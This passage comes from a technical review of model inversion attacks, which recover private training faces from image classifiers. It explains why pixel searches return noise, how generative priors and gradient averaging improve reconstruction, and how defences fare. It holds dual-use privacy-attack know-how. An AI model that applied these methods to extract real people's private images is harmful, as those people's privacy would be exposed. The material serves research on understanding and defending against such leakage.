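Suppose the model gives a real photograph of the target a score of 0.95 and an image of static a score of 0.9999. The static ranks slightly higher on score alone. But if a camera is a million times less likely to produce the static than the photograph, multiplying each score by that likelihood ranks the photograph higher by a factor of about 950,000.

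The 2014 warfarin attack used population weights as a prior, but the basic version of the 2015 face attack had no prior. The lack of one did little harm against softmax regression, because the model's weights were already blends of photographs.

### Too many answers

Zhang and colleagues call the classic attacker's problem "extremely ill-posed", meaning that the attacker's requirement does not single out one answer. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. The face recognisers in their test returned 1,000 scores, which always add up to 1, so an attacker who insisted on an exact value for every score would impose only 999 conditions. That generally leaves more than 11,000 independent directions in which the image can change slightly while all the scores stay the same. The classic attacker imposes a single condition, a high score for one person. (An attacker who solves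 for the training images from the weights has far more equations to work with, and on some small networks needs no prior.)

Gradient inversion, an attack on federated learning, has the same problem even though it starts from much more information. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that two different images can produce the same gradient even when the gradient contains many more numbers than the image. It also uses a generator to narrow the search. DCGAN, an early GAN design, makes a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, from a latent vector of 100 numbers.

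They also prove that if the generator can come close to the true image, the best latent vector will give an image close to it. The proof assumes that only the true image fits the gradient perfectly. A model inversion attacker can't assume this, because countless images score highly. The generator therefore has to rule out wrong answers as well as shorten the search.

A smaller search space does not by itself lead the search to recognisable images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images to get high scores from AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In one version, a small mathematical function computed the colour of each pixel from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used such functions to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could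 recognise, so the space contained recognisable images. The images the search found reached a median confidence of 88%, about what real photographs get, but people could not recognise most of them.

By contrast, Diff-MI, the diffusion attack described earlier, searches all the pixels with a learned prior and scores above 90%. Knowing which images are plausible seems to matter more than the number of unknowns.

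### Why the answer looks like noise

Bayes' rule explains why static is an acceptable answer for the classic attack, but not why the search finds static so readily. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple calculation. Take a linear score, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Now shift every pixel value by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift raises the score, and if the weights have an average size of m, the total gain is

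ε · m · n

For a 64 by 64 colour image, n is 12,288. With an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.02, the gain is 0.02 × 0.01 × 12,288, or about 2.5. If black is 0 and white is 1, a shift of 0.02 is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the score is the target's logit and the other logits don't change, a gain of 2.5 multiplies the target's odds by about 12, which raises a probability of 50% to 92%.

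Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only about 0.02. Visibly changing one part of the face is also inefficient. Altering 500 of the values by 0.3 each, enough to draw a beard, raises the score by at most 1.5 if their weights have the same average size. The most efficient way to reach a high score is to add a faint pattern across the whole image, and the gradient points directly toward that pattern. When the attacker starts from a blank image, there is no photograph underneath, so a viewer sees only the pattern.

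Goodfellow and colleagues found that such shifts also work on deep networks. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, shifting each pixel by about one brightness level was enough to change the label of a photograph.

However, this calculation does not by itself explain the failure on deep networks, because it applies just as well to softmax regression, where the pattern that the attacker adds came out as a recognisable face. Goodfellow and colleagues trained another linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a viewer would not connect its weights with either digit. Omitting the prior therefore does serious damage only if the changes that most affect the network's score look nothing like a face, which depends on the network and not on Bayes' rule.

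Deep networks are also far from linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly how networks behave along straight lines between images. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means that within a small region of image space their output is a weighted sum of the pixels, with different weights in each region. A photograph and its adversarial version lay in different regions, though they would share one if the linear explanation held. The path between them also crossed significantly more regions than a path in a random direction. The calculation with ε, m and n therefore shows that many tiny changes can add up, but it is not an accurate model of a deep network.

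### Does the search get stuck?

A rival explanation is that the optimiser is at fault. Chen, Jia and Qi (2020) wrote in *Improved Techniques for Model Inversion Attack*, an early version of the KED-MI paper, that gradient descent on a deep network "easily gets stuck in local minima", which could be meaningless patterns of pixels. A local minimum is a point where every small change makes the loss worse, although better points exist further away. Zhang and colleagues used the same language alongside their argument about the prior.

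The two explanations make different predictions. If pixel search fails because it gets stuck, it should stop at images with a poor identity loss, and a better optimiser should find the face. If it fails because of the objective, it should reach an excellent loss and still return noise.

The target networks did assign the classic attack's meaningless images to the right people, but Zhang and colleagues give no scores for them, and a label shows only that the right person scored higher than anyone else. In a similar experiment, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from the average training image with a little noise added, followed AlexNet's gradient with respect to the pixels, and stopped when confidence in the chosen class reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

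At that score the identity loss, −log p, is 0.0001. It cannot go below zero, so even a perfect photograph of the target could improve on the noise by at most 0.0001. Calling such an image a bad local minimum is misleading, because no image could do much better on the attacker's own objective.

When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added a penalty on large pixel values, the images became more recognisable and the confidence fell slightly, as the Bayesian argument predicts for even a crude prior. They traced the problem to how classifiers learn. A classifier divides up the whole space of images, and the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. A model that also estimated p(x) could discount the rest of the region, but in 2014 no generative model could handle such varied photographs, so they left testing this idea to others.

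They tried to teach the classifiers some of this knowledge by retraining them with the evolved images as an extra class. AlexNet became much harder to fool, and its median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88% to 12%. Retraining did not help a digit classifier. After 15 rounds, evolution still found unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

Changing the starting point also tests the rival explanation, because a search that gets stuck should do better if it begins near the answer. Zhang and colleagues started the classic attack from a blurred photograph of the target. The attack scored 0 to 1%, hardly better than from a blank image. Evidently, a high-scoring pattern lay closer to the blurred photograph than the sharp face did. *Deep Face Recognizer Privacy Attack* (2020) reported higher recognition rates when the search started from an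 image that a GAN's discriminator had accepted as a face. That test covered only two people, and its result fits either explanation, because a face-like start also adds prior knowledge that can survive the search.

### What optimisation still explains

Some searches do fail to reach a high score. When Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved images for AlexNet by mutating individual pixels, without gradients, the median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 generations. An attacker who has to search pixels without gradients may well get stuck at a low score.

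A subtler problem for generative attacks is that the cross-entropy gradient fades, which can leave the search unable to change most of an unsuitable starting face. Struppek and colleagues found that the choice of starting point mattered less than changing the loss function. Their attack generates 2,000 random faces and starts from the 200 that score highest for the target. Without this selection, accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

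But the fading gradient can't be why the classic attack produces noise, because the gradient fades only at high scores, after the classic search has met its objective.

### Neither half is enough

The best evidence that the prior matters is a comparison that Zhang and colleagues made in four settings. They tested three methods: the classic attack, which uses the target model without a prior; a generator that uses the prior without the target model; and their own attack, which uses both. In three of the settings, the attacker had a damaged photograph of the target. The "T" mask hides the eyes, nose and mouth, while the centre mask can leave part of the mouth visible. The ranges cover the same three target networks as before, with a face.evoLVe network used to evaluate the results.

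| What the attacker starts with | Target model only | Prior only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 28–46% |
| Blurred photograph | 0–1% | 6% | 43–51% |
| Photograph with a "T" mask | 11% | 20% | 58–64% |
| Photograph with a centre mask | 9–14% | 34% | 78–82% |

In every row, the combined attack scores well above the sum of the other two. A product of two factors would behave this way, since an image has to do well on both. The comparison is imperfect because the diversity loss had already fitted the combined attack's generator to the target network. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the generator merely produces a plausible face, or that the network holds nothing worth recovering.

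### How good the prior has to be

If the attack depends on the prior, a worse prior should give worse results. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the public data. They reduced the number of people in it from 1,000 to 100 and, in a separate test, replaced it with PubFig83, which has 13,600 photographs of 83 people, with sunglasses more common than in the original data. They used PubFig83 both unaltered and with the faces aligned, by rotating each photograph until the eyes were level and cropping away the background.

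| Target model | 1,000 people | 100 people | PubFig83 | PubFig83, aligned | Classic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 78% | 72% | 48% | 67% | 14% |
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 75% | 52% | 66% | 9% |
| face.evoLVe | 77% | 70% | 56% | 70% | 12% |

With a tenth of the public data, accuracy fell by at most 7 points. Switching to PubFig83 lowered it by 21 to 30 points, and alignment recovered more than half of that loss on two of the networks and just under half on ResNet-152. The public photographs' resemblance to the private ones seems to matter more than their number.

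In these tests, the attacker almost certainly already had a photograph of the target with the middle of the face hidden. The paper does not state what the attacker started with, but the scores are far above the 28 to 46% that the same attack achieved without a photograph. The classic attack's 14, 9 and 12% are exactly its scores with the centre mask, and the generative scores in the first column are close to those for that mask. (The paper labels the middle row LeNet, but the classic attack's 9% matches ResNet-152.) The visible part of the photograph supplies the pose, the lighting and the outline of the head, which a poor generator would otherwise get wrong. The drop in scores from using less data may therefore not stay small when the attacker has no photograph.

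Chen and colleagues attacked a VGG16 trained on CelebA, using different public data and no damaged photograph. The losses were proportionally larger.

| Public data | Attack of Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues' own attack |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, other people | 21% | 72% |
| FFHQ | 15% | 36% |
| FaceScrub | 3% | 13% |

FaceScrub has more photographs than FFHQ, about 107,000 compared with 70,000, but it produced a worse prior. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because of its low resolution, poor lighting and partly visible faces. FaceScrub also includes only 530 people, so the generator trained on it may have learned too narrow a range of faces.

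The design of the generator matters as well. When Struppek and colleagues replaced StyleGAN2 with BigGAN, another image generator, and trained it on the same FFHQ portraits, the accuracy of their attack on a FaceScrub network fell from 94% to 58%. They attributed the drop to BigGAN's poorer images and thought that more tuning would help. With the MetFaces generator, trained on faces from artworks, accuracy fell from 94% to 75% on the FaceScrub network and from 83% to 37% on a CelebA network of the same design.

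A prior can also be wrong in a way that more careful use of Bayes' rule does not cure. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, remarks that the success of generators "is not theoretically understood" and derives an attack from Bayesian inference. Instead of one best image, the attacker looks for a distribution q of latent vectors that minimises

average over q of −log p_f(y|G(z)) + λ · KL(q, prior)

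where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the generator's usual latent vectors. In the comparison by Struppek and colleagues, this attack scored 62% on a FaceScrub network. Their own attack used the same generator with no such penalty and scored 88%. The two differ in other ways too, including the loss. But Struppek and colleagues' test of the discriminator penalty points the same way, and Fang and colleagues note that later attacks have dropped that penalty. The generator helps most as a limit on which images are possible, and less as an estimate of how probable each one is.

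### Why some networks give away more than others

The prior explains why two attacks on the same network give different results much better than it explains why the same attack works better on some networks than others. Struppek and colleagues used the same FFHQ generator to attack three network designs. On CelebA, DenseNet-169 was the hardest to invert, at 73%, compared with 81% for ResNet-152 and 83% for ResNeSt-101. On FaceScrub, DenseNet-169 was the easiest, at 95%. Since the prior was the same each time, the differences must come from the networks or from how the search interacts with them.

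Zhang and colleagues' theorem about accurate models offers a partial answer. Suppose that the attacker knows the true prior and recovers the whole distribution p_f(x|y) rather than one image. The distance between this distribution and the true distribution of the person's photographs, again measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, works out as

a constant − U_f

The constant is the same for every network. U_f is the network's predictive power, which is the average of log p_f(y|x) − log p_f(y) over real photographs of the person. Here p_f(y) is the average score for that person over all faces. An ideal attacker recovers more when the photographs raise the score further above that average.

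According to this formula, two networks with equal predictive power are equally easy to invert. Equally accurate networks can still differ somewhat, because predictive power also depends on how confident a network is. But the formula averages only over real photographs, whereas an attacker searches among generated faces by following gradients. Networks with similar accuracy on real photographs can respond very differently to generated faces, and *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) looks for an explanation in the direction of their gradients.

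## The view that a generator filters noise out of the gradients

Classic and generative attacks both use the pixel gradient, which measures how fast the target model's loss changes with each pixel. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) plots this gradient during generative attacks. The gradients looked like noise even though the attacks were producing faces. To explain this, the paper proposes that the generator discards most of the noise at every step. It also proposes that a network is easier to invert when its gradients contain less noise to begin with, which would help explain why equally accurate networks differ in how easily they can be inverted.

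### Directions that stay among the faces

A 64 by 64 colour image is a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions, one for each colour value. Realistic face images fill only a thin, curved part of that space, called the image manifold. The Earth is a simpler example, with a curved surface in three-dimensional space. A traveller can go north or east and stay on the surface, or go straight up and leave it. The directions that stay on the surface at a given spot form a flat plane called the tangent space. Making the hair in a face image slightly longer moves the image in a tangent direction, while adding static moves it off the manifold.

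Such a set can be thin even by simple measurements. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions capture 90% of the variation among CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values each.

The images a generator can produce form their own manifold. If the generator's latent vector has k numbers, this manifold has at most k dimensions. The attacker hopes it lies close to the manifold of the private photographs.

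### What the generator does to a gradient

The pixel gradient g is a list of d numbers. The generator's Jacobian J is a table with d rows and k columns, where column i gives how fast each pixel changes as latent number i changes. The columns are therefore directions in which the generator can move the current image, and they span the tangent space.

The attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each latent number. A small change in latent number i moves the pixels along column i, so the loss changes at a rate equal to the product of column i and g. Collecting all k products gives

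latent gradient = Jᵀ g

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The attacker then subtracts η times this gradient from the latent vector, where η is the step size. For a small step, the image changes by J times the change in the latent vector:

change in image ≈ −η J Jᵀ g

Multiplying any vector by J gives a combination of J's columns, so the change lies in the tangent space. Any part of g at right angles to all the columns becomes zero when multiplied by Jᵀ, so it has no effect on the attack.

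A toy generator turns two latent numbers into an image of three pixels. Pixel 1 equals the first latent number, pixel 2 changes three times as fast as the second, and pixel 3 is always black. If the pixel gradient is (1, 1, 5), the latent gradient is (1, 3).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient g, which the classic attack follows | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| J Jᵀ g, which the generative attack follows | 1 | 9 | 0 |
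| Orthogonal projection of g | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The classic attack makes most of its changes to pixel 3, which is black in every image the generator can make. The generative attack doesn't change that pixel. But it changes pixel 2 nine times as much as pixel 1, although the two had equal gradients, because the factor of 3 is applied twice, once by Jᵀ and once by J.

An orthogonal projection would remove the part of g outside the tangent space and leave the rest unchanged. J Jᵀ does this only if the columns of J are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Otherwise it is a weighted projection, which gives more weight to the directions in which the generator changes the image fastest. Peng and colleagues call J Jᵀ an "unnormalized projector". Attacks such as Plug and Play change the weights again by using Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each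 entry of the latent vector. The change in the image still lies in the tangent space, because it is J times some change in the latent vector.

This account is compatible with the argument from Bayes' rule because it describes how the image prior affects a single step of the search. Limiting the possible images also limits the directions in which the search can move. The projection is not essential, though, since Diff-MI gets similar results while searching over pixels.

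### Why the gradients point away from faces

Melamed and colleagues identified one source of the noise. Training a fully connected network changes its pixel weights only by adding multiples of training images. If all the images lie in a subspace, the components of the weights perpendicular to it keep their random starting values. These components don't affect the score of any training image, but they do contribute to the pixel gradient.

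Melamed and colleagues proved this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With high probability, the part of the gradient at right angles to the data has a length of at least

√( (a/m) · (ℓ/d) / 2 )

where a of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d directions lie outside the subspace. With half the units active and 12,032 of 12,288 directions outside, the bound is about 0.49. If pixel values are around 1, a photograph has a length of about 111 in this space. At a constant slope of 0.49, moving it by 2 in the right direction would change the network's output by 1.

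Softmax regression trained from zero weights has no such leftovers, so when the data lie in a flat subspace, its gradient lies entirely within that subspace. This fits the recognisable faces that the classic attack recovered from the one-layer model in 2015.

The proof assumes a flat subspace and a network in which only the first layer is trained. But faces form a curved manifold, and VGG16 and ResNet-152 are deep convolutional networks, so the result only suggests a cause for the noise in their gradients. Melamed and colleagues also showed that starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the stray gradient.

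### Measuring the noise

To measure how much of a gradient lies in the tangent space, Peng and colleagues use an alignment score:

‖P g‖ / ‖g‖

Here P is the orthogonal projection onto the tangent space and ‖ ‖ is length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection. It is 1 for a gradient that lies in the tangent space and 0 for one at right angles to it. In the toy example it is √2/√27, or about 0.27.

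Even a random direction scores about √(k/d). Its squared length is, on average, spread evenly over all d dimensions, so a fraction k/d of it lies in the k tangent dimensions.

Peng and colleagues measured alignment in two ways. The first uses real training photographs, before any attack. They took the gradients of the network's logits and estimated the tangent space with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The autoencoder compresses a 64 by 64 colour image to an 8 by 8 by 4 block, so k = 256. With d = 12,288, the alignment expected by chance is √(256/12,288), or 0.144. Two ordinary face recognisers, VGG16 and face.evoLVe, scored about 0.15 and 0.18.

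The squared score is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the tangent space. It is 3.1% for face.evoLVe, compared with 2.1% by chance. At 3.1%, the part of the gradient that points away from realistic images is between five and six times as long as the part in the tangent space. A pixel search that follows the whole gradient will therefore move away from realistic faces almost immediately.

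The other measurement takes the loss gradients at the images that an attack generates and uses the attack's own generator to define the tangent space. The chance level depends on the generator and the image size.

| Attack | Latent numbers | Image size | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' attack with LOMMA; KED-MI with LOMMA | 100 | 64 × 64 | 0.090 |
| PLG-MI | 128 | 64 × 64 | 0.102 |
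| Plug and Play | 512 | 224 × 224 | 0.058 |

Scores were again low, and only slightly above chance for the first attack and Plug and Play. They also stayed flat while the target model's confidence in the chosen person rose steadily. PLG-MI scored higher than the other two low-resolution attacks, and Peng and colleagues suggest this may partly explain its success.

Earlier research used the score to study explanations, which are pictures showing which pixels influenced a classifier's decision. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) split such pictures for a digit classifier into a tangent part and the remainder. When they asked people which looked more structured, 580 of 600 answers favoured the tangent part and none favoured the remainder. The classifier's gradients scored 0.31 on average, three times the chance level of 0.1. This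 is much higher than the face recognisers' scores, and it fits the 2019 test in which the classic attack scored 40% on digits and 0% on faces, although the networks were different.

Bordt and colleagues also found that the score has a limit, because a random direction within the tangent space looks structured too, even though it has nothing to do with the network. A gradient that resembles a face is therefore weak evidence that the network holds information about that face. They also proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate while its gradients are at right angles to the manifold for nearly half of all images, so good training results do not guarantee alignment.

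### Networks trained for higher alignment

Peng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing a network's alignment and attacking it again. They started with a face.evoLVe network that recognised 100 people from CelebA and trained it for up to 30 more passes through the photographs. The new loss was the usual cross-entropy minus a multiple of the alignment score, which rewarded gradients that lay in the tangent space. They saved the network at several stages and attacked each version with Zhang and colleagues' method, using a StyleGAN generator and the improved loss of Nguyen and colleagues. They used another face.evoLVe network to evaluate the attacks.

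| Network | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

Networks A and B were easier to attack than the original even though they were less accurate. Predictive power alone would suggest the opposite. However, the gains in attack accuracy were small. From the original to B, attack accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, while the tangent share of the squared gradient rose from 3.1% to 11.5%.

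Gains of this size are hard to separate from chance, because Peng and colleagues attacked each network only once. Elsewhere in the paper, figures for the unmodified Plug and Play attack on a DenseNet-121 trained on FaceScrub range from 76.3% to 77.8%. The original network also did not get the additional training, which could explain some of the difference.

At the highest alignment, attack accuracy fell to eight points below the original. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the loss of test accuracy, since a network that distinguishes people less well reveals less about them. That agrees with Zhang and colleagues' theorem about predictive power, but the changes in attack accuracy don't match the changes in test accuracy well. The attack improved between the original and B even though test accuracy fell by 2.8 points, then lost 11 points of accuracy between B and C, where test accuracy fell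 by only 2 more. Another possible explanation is that the new loss rewards any gradient in the tangent space, including directions unrelated to the person's identity. A ResNet-152 network showed the same rise and fall, so the reversal is probably not specific to one network.

The argument for the training method also has a flaw. To save computation, Peng and colleagues align the sum of all the logits' gradients instead of each gradient separately, and they offer a proof that the sum's alignment score never exceeds the average of the separate scores. Suppose the tangent space is the first axis, and take the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each scores 0.71, but their sum, (2, 0), scores 1. Training can therefore raise the sum's score without aligning the separate gradients. The method still worked in practice for network B, whose loss gradients during an attack were clearly better aligned than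 the original's.

The derivation suggests why such a large change in alignment had so little effect. In the toy example, replacing the pixel gradient (1, 1, 5) with (1, 1, 0) raises the alignment score from 0.27 to 1. Both pixel gradients give the same latent gradient, so the generative attack takes the same step. Fine-tuning for alignment reduces noise that the generator would have removed anyway. Higher alignment can help a generative attack only if the tangent part also becomes more informative about the person, which the score does not measure.

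The noise should matter much more to the classic attack, which follows the whole gradient. Running that attack on networks A, B and C would test more directly whether noisy gradients cause its failure, but Peng and colleagues report only generative attacks on those networks.

### Averaging gradients over nearby images

AlignMI, the second method in the paper, reduces noise in the gradient during the attack without changing the network. At each step, the attacker makes 50 altered copies of the current image, computes the gradient for each and uses the average to update the image. Averaging tends to cancel noise that differs between copies and keeps the directions they share. One version of AlignMI alters the copies by adding random noise, and the other by cropping, flipping and slightly rotating them.

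Peng and colleagues added both versions to Plug and Play, using the FFHQ generator and an Inception-v3 model to measure attack accuracy. On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.8% with added noise and to 93.8% with the crops, flips and rotations. On a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, it rose from 86.1% to 88.4% and 91.3%, respectively. The modified attacks took about one and a half times as long as the originals, and about three times as long on larger networks.

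The gains were less consistent at low resolution. Added noise raised KED-MI's accuracy on VGG16 from 60% to 77%, while the other version lowered it by almost one percentage point. With FaceScrub as the public data, added noise lowered PLG-MI's accuracy from 32% to 30%. Peng and colleagues think that poor reconstructions give poor neighbours, whose gradients contain little information.

Alignment scores did rise when the attacker averaged the gradients, as the account predicts. But the attack may have improved for a different reason. For the version with added noise,

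average of ∇L(x + noise) = ∇ (average of L(x + noise))

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image x. Averaging the gradients is therefore the same as minimising the average loss over all the noisy copies. The attacker ends up looking for an image that keeps its high score under small changes, which also rules out many adversarial examples.

Plug and Play's final selection by random crops serves the same purpose, but Peng and colleagues left it out to evaluate more images. Leaving it out had lowered the score by 14 points in the original tests, so some of AlignMI's 12-point gain from crops, flips and rotations may only make up for the missing selection.

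### Does alignment predict which networks leak?

The hypothesis is about networks in general, and in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer tested it on a larger set of 48 target models. These covered two network designs, two face data sets and twelve training methods, eight of which were defences against inversion. For each model, they averaged 450 alignment scores from a Plug and Play attack, then tried to predict attack accuracy from that average alone.

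They fitted the relationship on 16 of the models and checked it on the other 32. Its pseudo-R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.244 on the fitted models and 0.085 on the held-out ones. As predicted, the fitted odds of a successful reconstruction rise with alignment, by a factor of about 1.85 for each 0.1 increase. But alignment is a very weak predictor of how much an unfamiliar model will leak. Adversarial robustness, the property behind the rival explanation in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), predicted leakage considerably better.

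Some individual results show where the relationship breaks down. These are for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, with an Inception-v3 judge.

| Training method | Alignment score | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.144 | 82% |
| NegLS (a defence that makes the network overconfident) | 0.216 | 11% |
| Trap-MID (a defence that adds a hidden trigger pattern) | 0.011 | 40% |
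| TL-DMI (a defence that leaves the early layers unchanged) | 0.034 | 15% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 0.420 | 68% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 0.393 | 43% |

The NegLS network has better alignment than the ordinary one but leaks far less under the standard attack. When Smith, Torp and Breuer changed the attack's loss and raised its learning rate, accuracy on the NegLS network rose to 69%. The gradients therefore contained usable information that the standard attack had missed, so this exception weakens the hypothesis less than it first appears to.

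The same changes make Trap-MID a worse exception. Its score of 0.011 is well below Peng and colleagues' chance level of 0.058 for this kind of generator, presumably because its gradients point towards the hidden trigger rather than faces. Yet the stronger attack reached 87%, more than the standard attack achieved on the undefended network.

The prediction still fails when the strongest attack is used on every network. Among the twelve ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, the rank correlation between alignment and attack accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2 for the standard attack and about zero for the strongest. The correlation rises to about 0.45 when an adversarially trained judge scores the reconstructions, so the result also depends on how leakage is measured. With only twelve networks, all three values are uncertain.

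Smith, Torp and Breuer still defend the account as a description of how inversion works. An alignment score comes from one attack's path through the generator's images, so it depends on the generator, the loss, the optimiser and the current reconstruction. A different attack on the same network can follow quite different gradients. They think alignment helps explain how an attack extracts a face, but that robustness is better for comparing networks because it does not depend on any particular inversion attack.

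With this reply, the derivation still stands, since it holds for any network and any differentiable generator, but much of the hypothesis that better-aligned networks are more vulnerable is lost. The objection about the attack's path also applies only to scores measured during an attack. Peng and colleagues' other score uses real photographs and a fixed autoencoder, so it would not depend on the later attack, but Smith, Torp and Breuer did not use it in their regression. It would take a lot of computation at their image size, because at 224 by 224 pixels the Jacobian for each photograph has 150,528 rows and 3,136 columns, about 150 times as many entries as at 64 by 64.

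## The view that the target network's features decide the outcome

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, a network's resistance to adversarial examples predicted leakage much better than its alignment score did. Another explanation of the classic attack's failure centres on this resistance. A deep network trained in the ordinary way relies heavily on patterns that help it tell classes apart but that people cannot see. If those patterns are the most efficient way to raise the network's score for a person, an attacker who maximises that score will draw them, and the picture will look like noise. On this view, the noise reflects what the network responds to, and the same attack would produce a face if the network relied on visible patterns.

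### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this idea a precise form. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over labelled images. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

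E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition.

Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network picks up both kinds. Adversarial training minimises a different quantity:

E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)]

At each step, the trainer finds the small change to an image that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. Non-robust features stop helping because these changes can reverse them, so the network has to rely on robust features, which tend to be visible.

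To show that ordinary photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly until a standard network assigned it to a wrong class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of normal test photographs correctly. When the wrong class followed a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat, a network trained on those images got 43.7% right. Guessing would get 10% right, and a normally trained network gets 95.3%. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of the training images always pointed to the wrong class, so the network must have learned the correct classes from the alterations.

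Another of their experiments is close to the classic attack. They changed the pixels of an unrelated image by gradient descent until the network's features for it approximately matched those of a chosen photograph. The result resembled the photograph when the network was adversarially trained, but looked more like the starting image when the network was standard.

### Why a gradient can favour faint patterns

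Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model simple enough to calculate by hand. The images of each class scatter around an average, y · μ, in a bell-shaped cloud with covariance Σ. The best classifier is linear, and its gradient points along

Σ⁻¹ μ

If the patterns in the image vary independently, this divides each pattern's average strength by its variance.

Suppose there are two patterns. The bold one's strength has an average and standard deviation of 1, and the faint one's has an average and standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, since either alone would identify the class about 84% of the time. But their variances are 1 and 0.01, so the gradient contains ten times as much of the faint pattern as of the bold one.

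Robust training acts as if the covariance were larger:

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ gets smaller as the adversary gets stronger. The last row of the table uses λ = 2.

| | Bold pattern | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength in the class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gradient after standard training | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient after robust training | 0.54 | 0.17 |

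An attacker who starts from a blank image and follows a standard network's gradient mostly draws the faint pattern. The cosine similarity between that gradient and the average image is 0.20. After robust training it is 0.98, and the attacker draws something close to the average image. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as a way to impose a prior on the features that a network learns. Prior knowledge can therefore help an attack by shaping the network's features as well as by guiding the attacker's search.

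This model has no hidden layers, so depth alone cannot explain why gradients favour faint patterns. The length of training may matter too, because the first step from zero moves a linear model's weights along μ, the plain difference between the classes, and only further training brings them towards Σ⁻¹μ. This could help explain why only some linear models yield recognisable pictures.

### The same attack on different networks

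The experiments in *Robust or Private?*, by Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, bear most directly on the classic failure because they applied the same attack to different networks. The targets were three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a normally trained VGG16, a normally trained wide ResNet, and another wide ResNet trained adversarially on images whose colour values could each be changed by up to 10 of 255 levels.

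The simplest of their three attacks is close to the 2015 method. It starts from a uniform grey image and follows the gradient of the chosen class's logit, and its only image prior is keeping pixel values in the valid range. It produced sharp lines and edges with little meaning against the standard VGG16, and fractal and checkerboard patterns against the standard ResNet. It recovered clearer pictures of a single object from the adversarially trained ResNet.

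| | VGG16, standard | Wide ResNet, standard | Wide ResNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 99.2% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| Validation accuracy | 82.2% | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Steps until the network predicts "bird" | – | 3 | 1,136 |
| Logit of the reconstructed bird | – | 150 | 44 |
| Average logit on training images | – | 11 | 7 |
| Pixel distance to the most similar training image | 132.5 | 97.1 | 82.4 |

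The standard ResNet labelled the grey image a bird after three small steps, far too few to make it look like one. Random starting images gave much the same result, so high-scoring noise evidently lies close to almost any starting point.

Mejia and colleagues then gave the standard ResNet the bird image they had recovered from the adversarially trained one. Its logit was 21, almost twice the average for training images but far below the 150 the noise had reached. The standard network therefore responded strongly to a recognisable bird, but the search did not produce such images because noise gave even higher logits.

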